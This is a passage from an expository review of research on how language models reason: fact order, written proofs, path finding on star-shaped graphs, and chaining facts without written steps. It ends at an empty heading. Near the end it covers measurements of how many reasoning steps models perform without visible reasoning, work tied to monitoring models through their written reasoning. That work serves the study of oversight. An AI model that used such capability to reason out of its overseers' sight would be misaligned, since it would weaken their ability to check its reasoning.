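Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, propose as a general rule that models do better when a problem presents its facts in the order the solution uses them. They started with Befunge, a programming language in which arrows change the direction the program runs in. They generated 200 one-line programs for each pattern of movement and asked GPT-4o what each would print. It did best on programs that ran only from left to right, and much worse on those that started from the right-hand end or crossed the line several times. Repeated crossings also add steps, so the fairest comparison is between programs that ran only rightwards and those that ran only leftwards,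 but the leftward programs started with a jump to the far end, which gave GPT-4o one more rule to apply.

They then took maths problems whose facts appeared in a different order from the reference solution and had GPT-4o rewrite them to match that order. The sets ranged from school word problems to the AIME, a difficult American competition. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all became more likely to get a problem right on most of their attempts. After the rewriting, a model could also solve some AIME problems that it had previously failed on every attempt.

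GPT-4o received only the list of facts when it rewrote each problem, but the order of that list is a hint about how to solve the problem, so some of the gain may come from the hint. Zhou and colleagues also tested versions with the facts in reverse order. These usually lowered accuracy, but by less than the matching order raised it, and in two cases accuracy was slightly higher than on the originals. So rewriting may help a little whatever the order.

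### Why order might matter

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text to mention things in the order they were given, and that this habit interferes when a solution needs a different order. To measure the habit without real mathematics, they generated meaningless problems that look like maths and replaced the nouns with terms from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. They compared the order of these terms in the problem and in the model's response using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. They divided this distance by the length of the longer sequence to get a score from 0, for the same order, up to 1.

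The twelve models each attempted 300 problems and scored between 0.425 (Mixtral) and 0.788 (a Qwen3 reasoning model). Models with higher scores tended to rank higher on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.87 for the coding ranking and 0.85 for the maths ranking.

This is weak evidence for the proposed cause. Newer and larger models are better at most things, so many traits would correlate with their rankings. Repetition also raises the score. If a problem mentions A, B and C, a response that mentions them in the order C, B, A scores 0.67, while one that keeps the original order but mentions each term four times before moving on scores 0.75. Dividing by length does not fix this, although Zhou and colleagues argue that it does. Reasoning models write far more than others, and they have the two highest scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also does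 not fit the pattern, since it scored only 0.559 but ranked 21st in coding, far above several models with higher scores.

Some indirect support comes from psychology. Reversing the premises of a problem can stop people from falling for certain fallacies, and *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the same effect in most of the language models it tested. Either training on human text or a shared difficulty with tracking several premises at once would explain the resemblance.

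The main rival explanation is the network's architecture. Most language models use causal attention, which means each token can use information only from the tokens before it. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found that models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions was more than 14 percentage points higher when a background passage came before the question and options than when it came after. They attribute the gap to causal attention, because a model that reads the options first processes them without the passage. Something similar could happen in a proof. If "every tosk is a fenn" comes before the facts that make Max a tosk, the network processes the rule without the information that it applies to Max. But this should matter less once a model writes out its reasoning, since every token it writes can use the whole problem.

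These explanations are compatible, and an attempt to fix the problem did not distinguish between them. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 1,000 problems whose facts were out of order. On competition maths, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 38.9% to 44.4%, Mixtral fell from 29.6% to 20.4% and Gemma 3 did not change. Asking the models to put the facts in order first also gave mixed results. A habit learned from trillions of tokens might easily survive fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so these results are weak evidence against the training explanation.

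A model can reason well while still representing order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared 16 small models on chains of two or three lookups with the rules shuffled. The more accurate models had internal states that distinguished the orders more clearly. The link was weaker for three lookups, and Tao does not claim that it is causal.

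### When written proofs help

The worked examples of search that Saparov and He used in 2022 did not help, but there were only eight of them. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on search at a much larger scale. They built a set of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false sentences using words such as "and", "or" and "implies". Each statement comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and the proofs include dead ends and backtracking.

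The researchers fine-tuned some models to answer "true" or "false" immediately and others to write the proof first. They trained the models on statements with shorter proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones. They describe each family of statements by its depth, the number of distinct stages in a proof, and its breadth, the number of different statements of a given size. Broad, shallow families are like a boule, a round loaf, and narrow, deep ones are like a baguette. The table gives accuracy for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder models they trained.

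| Family of statements | Shape | Answer only | Proof first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of propositional logic | broad | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Only "implies" | broad | 34.8% | 76.4% |
| Is this item in the list? | narrow | 100% | 96.6% |
| Pigeonhole problems | narrow and very deep | 83.4% | 36.6% |

In a pigeonhole problem, the model is told which holes each pigeon can use and must decide whether some hole has to hold two pigeons. Writing proofs made the models much worse at these problems, mainly because 49.4% of the attempts never reached an answer. Of those that did, about 72% were right, still a smaller share than with direct answers. The Kempner Institute's summary, also called *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), suggests that long proofs dilute the information a model needs. That idea comes from a mathematical analysis of a one-layer network on a simpler task, and Tong and colleagues say it does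 not fully explain the larger models' failures.

These families differ in their share of true statements as well as in shape. In the "implies" family, 99% of the training statements were true but only 14% of the test statements were. The models that answered directly had largely learned the shortcut of answering "true", and writing proofs made them less dependent on it. When true and false statements count equally, the advantage of writing proofs shrinks from about 42 points to about 10.

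Direct answers to the pigeonhole problems may also depend on a shortcut. The 51,000 statements are 36 problems bracketed in different ways, and Tong and colleagues split them into training and test sets by proof length, not by problem. A model could therefore have learned which of the 36 are true. The list question is different because checking whether an item appears in a list is an exact method that needs no long proof.

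The proof was often wrong even when the final answer was right. Tong and colleagues used Lean to check 100 outputs per family from a smaller model. In the "implies" family, 59 answers were right, but only 23 of those had reasoning that passed Lean's check at every step. All these models learned to imitate fixed proofs, so the results may not apply to reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.

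### How far the 2022 finding holds for reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), including Saparov, investigated Saparov and He's question in reasoning models. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 a list of if-then facts, a starting point and a goal, and asked for the next step of the proof. They controlled how much lookahead each problem needed, using a measure from earlier work on training networks to search graphs. The measure is the number of rounds of search a solver needs to identify the right next step, where each round goes one step further along every branch, and it equals one at the fork in the lorp puzzle.

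R1 and o3 handled far more than that, so they could compare branches up to a point. Their accuracy began to collapse somewhere between 10 and 64 rounds and eventually fell to about the level of guessing, which is one in two with two branches and one in four with four.

R1's failures also look different from greedy choice. Rameshkumar and colleagues read its reasoning on 20 very large problems, written as lists of links between numbers, where it had wrongly concluded that no route existed. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a listed link. R1 was searching, but it lost the correct branch. A model that searches can also recover from a misleading step, though this makes the proof longer. In one example in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave a correct proof that was much longer than the eight steps needed.

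Order still affected these models. Even when each link led to only one other, leaving no choice of path, they failed on long chains if the links were shuffled but were nearly perfect if the links appeared in the order of use. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that shuffling raised accuracy on one type of logic problem, apparently because it broke up groups of neighbouring clauses that had suggested the wrong structure.

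The newest results are much better. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 shuffled facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. With high reasoning effort, the model got 99.9% right on lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people it got 94.0% right, but only 65.0% when some of the facts used "behind" instead of "in front of".

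Jiang and Zhai point out that the question has a shortcut. A person at the end of the line appears in only one fact, and that fact is enough to answer, so a high score does not prove that GPT-5.4 followed the chain. They also found that reshuffling the facts changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but this compares one random order with another, so these models might still do better with the facts in the order they are used.

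## Finding a path in a star-shaped graph

A model can fail a proof puzzle for several reasons, because it has to choose between valid steps, keep track of many facts and avoid inventing new ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task with only one real choice. It uses a path-star graph, which has a central node and several arms of equal length. The prompt lists the links in random order and names the centre and the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path between them. This example with three arms comes from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*:

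```
      ┌──> 8 ──> 2 ──> 7
4 ────┼──> 5 ──> 10 ─> 6
      └──> 9 ──> 1 ──> 3
```

The prompt might list the links as 2→7, 4→5, 9→1, 8→2, 10→6, 4→9, 1→3, 5→10 and 4→8, with 4 as the start and 7 as the goal. The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph.

Three links lead out of node 4, the centre, and nothing near it shows which one leads to 7. A solver could follow each arm outwards until one reaches 7. Working backwards from 7 is easier because only one link leads into each node, so the solver can go from 7 to 2, then to 8, then to 4. But the model has to write the path from the centre outwards, so it needs to trace the arm before it can write the 8.

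### How the model learns to copy

Because teacher forcing shows the model the correct earlier tokens, it splits the path into four separate predictions:

| Token to predict | Correct tokens already shown | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | Copy the start from the prompt |
| 8 | 4 | Trace the arm back from 7 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | Find the link that starts with 8 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | Find the link that starts with 2 |

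Only the 8 requires lookahead. The model can copy each later node from a single link in the list, and it quickly learns to do this. After that, it learns almost nothing more from the later nodes, even though they make up the arm it needs to trace. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat is a shortcut because it works only if the previous node is correct. That is always true in training, but when the model writes its own answer, a wrong first choice makes the rest of the path wrong too.

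The 8 is hard to learn by itself because the model has to chain several lookups inside the network, and training rewards the chain only if every lookup is right. If the network could use any of ten operations at each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations, and one with three correct steps would usually score no better than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. They note an exception for networks that tend to repeat the same operation at every step, which would leave only ten possibilities to try in this example.

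The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of each shape: a small transformer, the older language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, with different labels and a different order of links, so the test problems were no larger. On most shapes, the networks learned the training graphs perfectly but did no better than guessing on new ones. On graphs with five arms, where guessing is right 20% of the time, they scored between 19.1% and 20.2%.

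Two changes to the training helped. In the first, the network wrote the path in reverse, as 7, 2, 8, 4, so it could find each node with a single lookup. In the second, which the researchers call teacherless training, they replaced the earlier answer tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the network had nothing to copy from and had to predict the whole path from the prompt. The table gives the share of complete paths that GPT-2 Large got right.

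| Arms | Nodes per arm, with the centre | Guessing | Standard training | Reversed path | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

The results with reversed paths show that the network can do the lookups. Teacherless training is less reliable. With it, the small transformer learned only the easiest graph shape and Mamba learned none, probably because, with nothing to copy, the networks could not even fit the training graphs. When teacherless training did work, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it had found the backward route by itself.

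Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested for the cheat directly by giving the networks a randomly chosen first node. Except on graphs with 20 arms, which the networks had barely learned, they followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When given the right first node, the small transformer completed even 40-node arms almost perfectly, so errors do not build up along the path, unlike in the formula for long multiplication.

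The researchers argue that checking and backtracking afterwards cannot make up for a model's failure to learn to plan. That claim seems too strong for this task. A program that rejected every path ending at the wrong node and sampled another would soon find the right arm, although the program would then be doing the search by trial and error.

Copying does not seem to directly harm the learning of the first node. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to give only that node, with nothing to copy, it still scored 18.9% with five arms. Frydenlund found the same with a smaller transformer trained on two million graphs: none of 11 training runs succeeded at any size. So the first node is hard to predict on its own. Copying matters because the other tokens could have helped the model learn the first node, but they no longer do once the model can predict them by copying.

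### Why small changes make the task learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, but did not test, that other tasks such as story writing may suffer from the same problem. A story often has to set up a conflict whose explanation comes much later, and a model that learns to predict each event from the events before it may never learn to plan the explanation first.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, replies that the failure depends on details of the task and that ordinary next-token training can overcome it. Frydenlund first tested a new set-up, in which the question came before the graph and the model saw new graphs throughout training, but small transformers still could not learn even a nine-node graph with two arms. Several independent changes then made the task learnable.

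One change was to let the goal be any node on an arm during training. In the example, if the goal is 8, the model can copy it from the prompt. It has to look up one link backwards if the goal is 2, and two links if the goal is 7. The model can therefore learn one lookup and then add another. If the goal is always at the end of the arm, the model gets no credit until it can do the full chain of lookups. Training on arms of different lengths has a similar effect.

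Another change was to hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens. If the 8 is hidden, the model can't find the 2 by copying from the link 8→2, but it can look up which node leads to 7, a step it also needs to find the 8. Frydenlund also trained models on graphs whose arms had side branches and tested them on plain stars. Some of these models learned to solve the stars, although training on stars alone had failed.

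Frydenlund argues that these changes all break the task into subtasks. Moving the goal and varying the length still let the model copy later nodes, so preventing this cheat is not necessary for learning the task. The model fails on the original task because the training signal gives no reward for part of the backward chain.

Frydenlund also claims that the difficulty has little to do with planning. In one experiment, models had to list the first node of every arm with the node at its end before answering. They learned to list and sort the first nodes but usually could not match them with the right ends, and only four of 80 runs learned the task. Matching a given first node with its end requires no choice between arms, so the models were failing to reconstruct an arm from shuffled links. This identifies the problem more precisely, but the task is still relevant to planning, because looking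 ahead on these graphs consists of reconstructing arms.

The two accounts agree that the model gets too little training on intermediate steps, but differ on how far the problem extends beyond this task. Ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of most problems, so the failure is probably milder there, but Frydenlund tested only graphs. None of the changes kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous. The results also depended on the set-up. Letting the goal vary worked in only three of 20 runs under conditions close to the original ones. This refutes the claim that next-token training cannot learn the task, but does not show that it learns the task reliably.

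Some of the best results come from training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) describes a 2025 paper by Saparov and colleagues, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, in which small transformers trained on such a mixture searched at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single forward pass. According to Frydenlund, larger graphs were still hard to learn, and having the models write out their search did not solve the problem.

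### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Xu and colleagues tested how much lookahead a model can learn without help from easier problems. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth (the number of links from the centre to the goal) and asked it only for the first node after the centre. The example graph has a depth of three. They left out graphs with a depth of two because the first node is then right next to the goal, so a single lookup finds it.

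Graphs with more arms are harder to guess, so the researchers converted accuracy into a score that they call skill. With k arms,

Skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill of 0 means accuracy at chance, and a skill of 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. A depth counted as reached if a model scored detectably above chance for at least one of five arm counts, so a model could reach a depth without mastering it.

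| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The tiny transformer's success at depth three is compatible with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues present it as a contradiction. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's tests had five nodes including the centre, which is a depth of four, and the tiny transformer fails at that depth too. Adding attention heads or using up to 32 layers did not help. The larger models did better on graphs with many arms, but the greatest depth they could solve rose slowly.

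In almost every case, a network first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. It then either suddenly became almost perfect on new graphs or memorised the training graphs and never improved. An all-or-nothing training signal should produce this pattern.

Models trained at a depth of six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Yet the best models trained at a depth of five beat chance when tested at a depth of eight. These depth-five models had learned a procedure that they could repeat more times than training required, which the models trained on deeper graphs did not learn.

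Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish between discovering a strategy, which depends on the training signal, and executing it, which depends on how many steps the network can carry out. Training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs makes discovery much easier, because each extra step only repeats an operation the model already knows. After mixed training, even a small network can execute 15 steps, far more than three, so failing at a depth of four or six does not mean that transformers cannot compute the answer.

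The fine-tuned models also made execution errors on deeper graphs. Their wrong answers were often nodes on the correct arm but too far from the centre, as if they had answered 2 instead of 8. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model had traced the right arm but stopped early.

The researchers also examined the tiny transformer's attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. When the transformer solved a graph with at least three arms, its attention was concentrated on the correct arm, and with four or five arms, attention moved from the goal towards the centre in successive layers. On graphs it failed to solve, its attention was spread evenly. This is consistent with the network tracing the path backward from the goal, but attention patterns alone do not prove that it did so.

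The exact limits are less certain than the distinction. GPT-4o trained on only 100 graphs of each kind. At a depth of five, it was almost perfect with two, three, five and ten arms but no better than guessing with four, while Qwen3-32B succeeded only with four and five arms. Four arms should not be harder than ten, so whether a model learns the strategy probably depends partly on chance, and more training runs or more data might raise the limit. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. Given examples alone, it had an average skill of 0.82 at a depth of five and 0.63 at six.

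The models did much better when the researchers trained them to write the path backwards from the goal, such as 7, 2, 8, with the last number as the answer. After about 20 training updates, the Qwen models solved nearly every graph at a depth of 20, the greatest tested. The tiny transformer also learned most graph shapes, though it failed on some with many arms. Xu and colleagues see this contrast as support for monitoring models through their written reasoning. It also agrees with the proof experiments by Rameshkumar and colleagues, in which reasoning models that could write at length searched well beyond seven steps.

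They then tried to train the tiny network to do the steps internally by deleting the written steps one at a time during training, as Bai and colleagues did to train networks to multiply. The network reached a depth of six on graphs with two arms but stayed at a depth of three on graphs with three to five arms. Written steps can therefore help a network discover a strategy, but this small network could not always carry it out internally.

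### Predicting more than the next token

Training a model to predict further ahead can also help it learn to find the first node. In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict later tokens during training, but the model still writes one token at a time afterwards. In the example, a model that has seen only the 4 would have to predict both 8 and 2. It hasn't seen the 8 yet, so it can't copy the 2 from the link 8→2, but it can find the 2 by looking one link back from the goal. Looking back one more link then gives the 8.

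Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using graphs with two arms of five nodes. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training graphs. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data the researchers used.

They then tested binary trees, where every node on the way to the goal has two branches and copying no longer works. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn these trees when they were larger or had more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most cases. Its advantage therefore can't come only from removing the cheat.

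Huang and colleagues offer another explanation. They prove that in a simplified two-layer network on a very small star, the extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal. The first layer learns to find the goal, and the second learns to find the node before it. Next-token training mixes the signals for the two layers, which makes these two steps hard to learn. The proof covers only arms with two links, but the researchers saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on larger stars.

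The benefit varied between tasks. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On logic problems that involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, it rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. During training, a small extra network receives the model's current state and the next token, and predicts the state that follows. It doesn't receive the list of links, so it can predict the state after the 8 correctly only if the state at the 4 contains information about what comes next on the arm. This encourages the model to work out the arm before it writes the first node.

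With 200,000 training graphs, the method solved close to 100% of stars with two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five and seven arms of seven. Multi-token prediction did not work consistently across the three. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result, since they used a smaller graph and more than twice as much data. The findings suggest that predicting tokens further ahead helps with the star task but doesn't make it easy.

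Neither method has such a large effect on ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on standard language tests was 58.8% with next-token training and 59.2% with next-latent prediction, while multi-token prediction brought no improvement. Either these tests require little lookahead or, as Frydenlund's argument would predict, ordinary text already supplies enough easy subtasks. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, still used multi-token prediction in training.

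### A graph in memory and a search on the page

The star task becomes much easier if the model has already memorised the graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used one very large star for all training and testing, instead of putting a new graph in each prompt. They trained the model to memorise every link and to find the paths to some of the end nodes, then tested it on paths to the others. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, models could predict the first node of these unseen paths with accuracy as high as 100%, even when their path training had covered only the first node.

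This is surprising because Nagarajan's earlier argument implies that the first node should be very hard to learn in isolation. If the model stored each link as a separate fact, it would have to chain up to ten lookups with no training on the steps in between. But during training, the internal representations of nodes on the same arm became similar, so the model could find the first node with one comparison, by picking the neighbour of the centre most similar to the goal. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory. It appeared even in models that had only memorised links and had not been trained to find paths. When the researchers prevented the representations from changing, the models failed.

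The result shows that the difficulty of a search depends on how the model stores the graph. If training has already placed related things close together, the model may not need a long chain of lookups. This does not solve the original task, in which the model must search a new graph whose geometry it could not learn in advance.

For new graphs, writing out the search steps remains the most dependable solution, and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn to search this way. The paper studies depth-first search, which follows one branch to a dead end and then goes back to try another. On the example graph, a written search might run 4, 5, 10, 6, 10, 5, 4, 8, 2, 7. At each step, the model moves to an unvisited node if a link leads to one, and otherwise steps back. No token requires lookahead, so ordinary next-token training gives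 the model useful feedback at every step.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn this rule from one small graph whose labels change constantly, and can then apply it correctly to every graph with the same number of nodes. In their experiment, the trained network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 search positions from 300 random graphs. The proof depends on conditions that make learning easier, because the researchers designed the training graph for the purpose and set the first layer by hand. It therefore does not conflict with the difficulties that Saparov and colleagues had in training models to write out searches of larger graphs.

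Ma and Sojoudi also worked out how far ahead a deeper network could look before each move. Each layer can combine what earlier layers have found, so if every node already has information about the nodes within four links, the next layer can extend that to eight. In their construction, a network with k layers looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 33 steps for eight layers. The tiny transformer in Xu and colleagues' experiments also had eight layers, but it learned to look three steps ahead. The comparison gives some idea of the gap between what a network of that depth can compute and what it learns in training, although Ma and Sojoudi set their networks' weights by hand and allowed tokens to use information from later in the text, which most language models cannot do.

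## Questions that chain two or more facts

On star-shaped graphs, models often failed to chain links that were in the prompt. A question can also require them to chain facts memorised during training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) includes the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Answering it takes two hops. Johansson was born in 1984, and the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. Researchers call the intermediate answer, here 1984, the bridge.

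A model can also reach this answer by two shortcuts. Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in a lot of text, and the model may have learned a direct link between them. Or it may guess the United States because that country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other. Asking about Alicia Vikander, a Swedish actor born in 1988, would distinguish the three methods. Chaining gives South Korea, a direct link would probably give Sweden, and guessing gives the United States.

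*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that direct links can form. The researchers trained a small transformer to write out paths through an artificial graph. Late in training, the model began to replace frequently used paths with single steps, as if a model that had learned David → John → Kim began to go straight from David to Kim. They call this path compression. Each training example contained the whole path, so its endpoints had appeared together, as Johansson and the United States do in ordinary text.

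### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning", to test whether models really chain facts. They excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, since a model could have learned a direct link between the two. To prevent guessing, they also chose the relations and facts carefully and removed questions that a model might get right by giving a common answer or relying on a partial match. The first filter can only be approximate, because AI companies rarely publish their training text.

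The results depended heavily on the type of bridge. Yang and colleagues report latent composability, which is roughly how often a model that knows the separate facts answers the combined question correctly without written steps. The best models reached 80% when the bridge was a country but only 5% when it was a year. The Johansson question has a year as its bridge, so a correct answer is especially likely to come from a shortcut.

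Models did much better when they could write out their reasoning. Once a model has written "1984", it only has to look up who hosted the 1984 Olympics, which is a one-hop question.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the bridge in the models' internal states. They found it more often on the kinds of question where latent composability was higher, as we would expect if the models were really chaining facts, but this is only a correlation. Circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku provides better evidence. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that this tracing found both circuits that really chain two facts and circuits that take a shortcut, so a single model can use both methods.

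### Facts that the model has never seen together

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training text by inventing the facts. In one of their fictional families, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is which city Russ's spouse was born in. No direct link between Russ and Showing can exist, because the two names never appear in the same training document.

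The researchers made 693 such families. For 450 of them, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to chain the facts. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. The researchers wrote each question in 30 ways and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

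All four models learned the separate facts and could chain them in writing, but without written steps they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question, so they had not made partial progress that the accuracy score missed.

Balesni and colleagues first concluded from this kind of result that models cannot compose separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate steps. They also found that Llama 3 8B sometimes succeeded when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of chaining because, as they suggest, the model could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing.

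They later revised their conclusion. Their strongest evidence that models can chain separately learned facts comes from combining invented facts with real ones. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned who created Scala in pretraining. Across 17 such datasets, it recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, far above chance but well below the roughly 65% it would have reached by chaining every pair of facts it knew.

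Balesni and colleagues' claim that shortcuts cannot explain this success is slightly too strong, because names can be cues. One of their fictional people, born in Finland, is called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But a surname gives no hint about someone's favourite programming language, so the main conclusion seems right. They also say that composition works as long as either fact comes from the original training, but they did not test a real first fact followed by an invented second one.

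These results lead them to warn that a success may be spurious if the model memorised the answer or used a direct link to it. They add that a failure may also be spurious if the experiment differs too much from how leading models learn, as fine-tuning on a few hundred invented families probably does.

### Newer models without written steps

Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on real facts that are unlikely to appear together. The models had to answer immediately. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. He also avoided first hops such as "the 17th US president", which is so familiar that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson.

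| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Without written reasoning, every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5, at least, did not fail for lack of knowledge, since it got 99.7% of the single hops right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Most of the intermediate answers were numbers. Questions like these were the hardest in SOCRATES, so the results suggest that newer models have improved a lot on them. But the improvement is uneven, because Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4 without written reasoning.

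The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 were measured with filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no information about the problem. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two hops and from 5% to 7% on three. Repeating the question had a similar effect. Filler gives the network more positions to compute at but no more layers, so it does not lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. The extra positions may let the model try more lookups in parallel.

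Models are much better at parallel lookups than at lookups that depend on each other. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right in all 128 attempts when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, two numbers they could look up at once. They were also asked a harder question, to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which requires using the sum for another lookup. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

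Users cannot turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt started its answer for it and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results. The model's failure on four-hop questions makes this less likely, since hidden reasoning should have let it solve those too. Greenblatt also cautions that the questions came from a small set of templates and that the choice of facts affected the results. With better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro's fell to 53%, so the gap almost disappeared.

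Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends this work to 43 benchmarks. It measures how long people typically take on tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing out its steps. The figure was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and it has been doubling roughly once a year across frontier models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to be well above that trend. In a LessWrong post, Subramani mentions early signs of a 30-minute horizon and describes initially suspecting that Astra had seen the test problems in training. To check, Subramani wrote new questions and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. Astra was never worse than Sol. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, even when some facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three.

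Four of the questions ask for the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, then for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. They differ in how they identify the capital, and each one in the table takes one more hop than the one before it.

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
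| The last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

These questions leave some room for shortcuts. Few airports carry an inventor's name, so a model might identify the inventor without working out the capital. Most surnames have four to nine letters, so a guess at the element would be right about one time in six, and Astra's 20% on the longest question is little better than that. But Astra's accuracy fell steadily as the geography became more complicated, which should not have happened if it had skipped the geography. This suggests that Astra was using at least some of the intermediate steps.

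### Looking up the second fact too late

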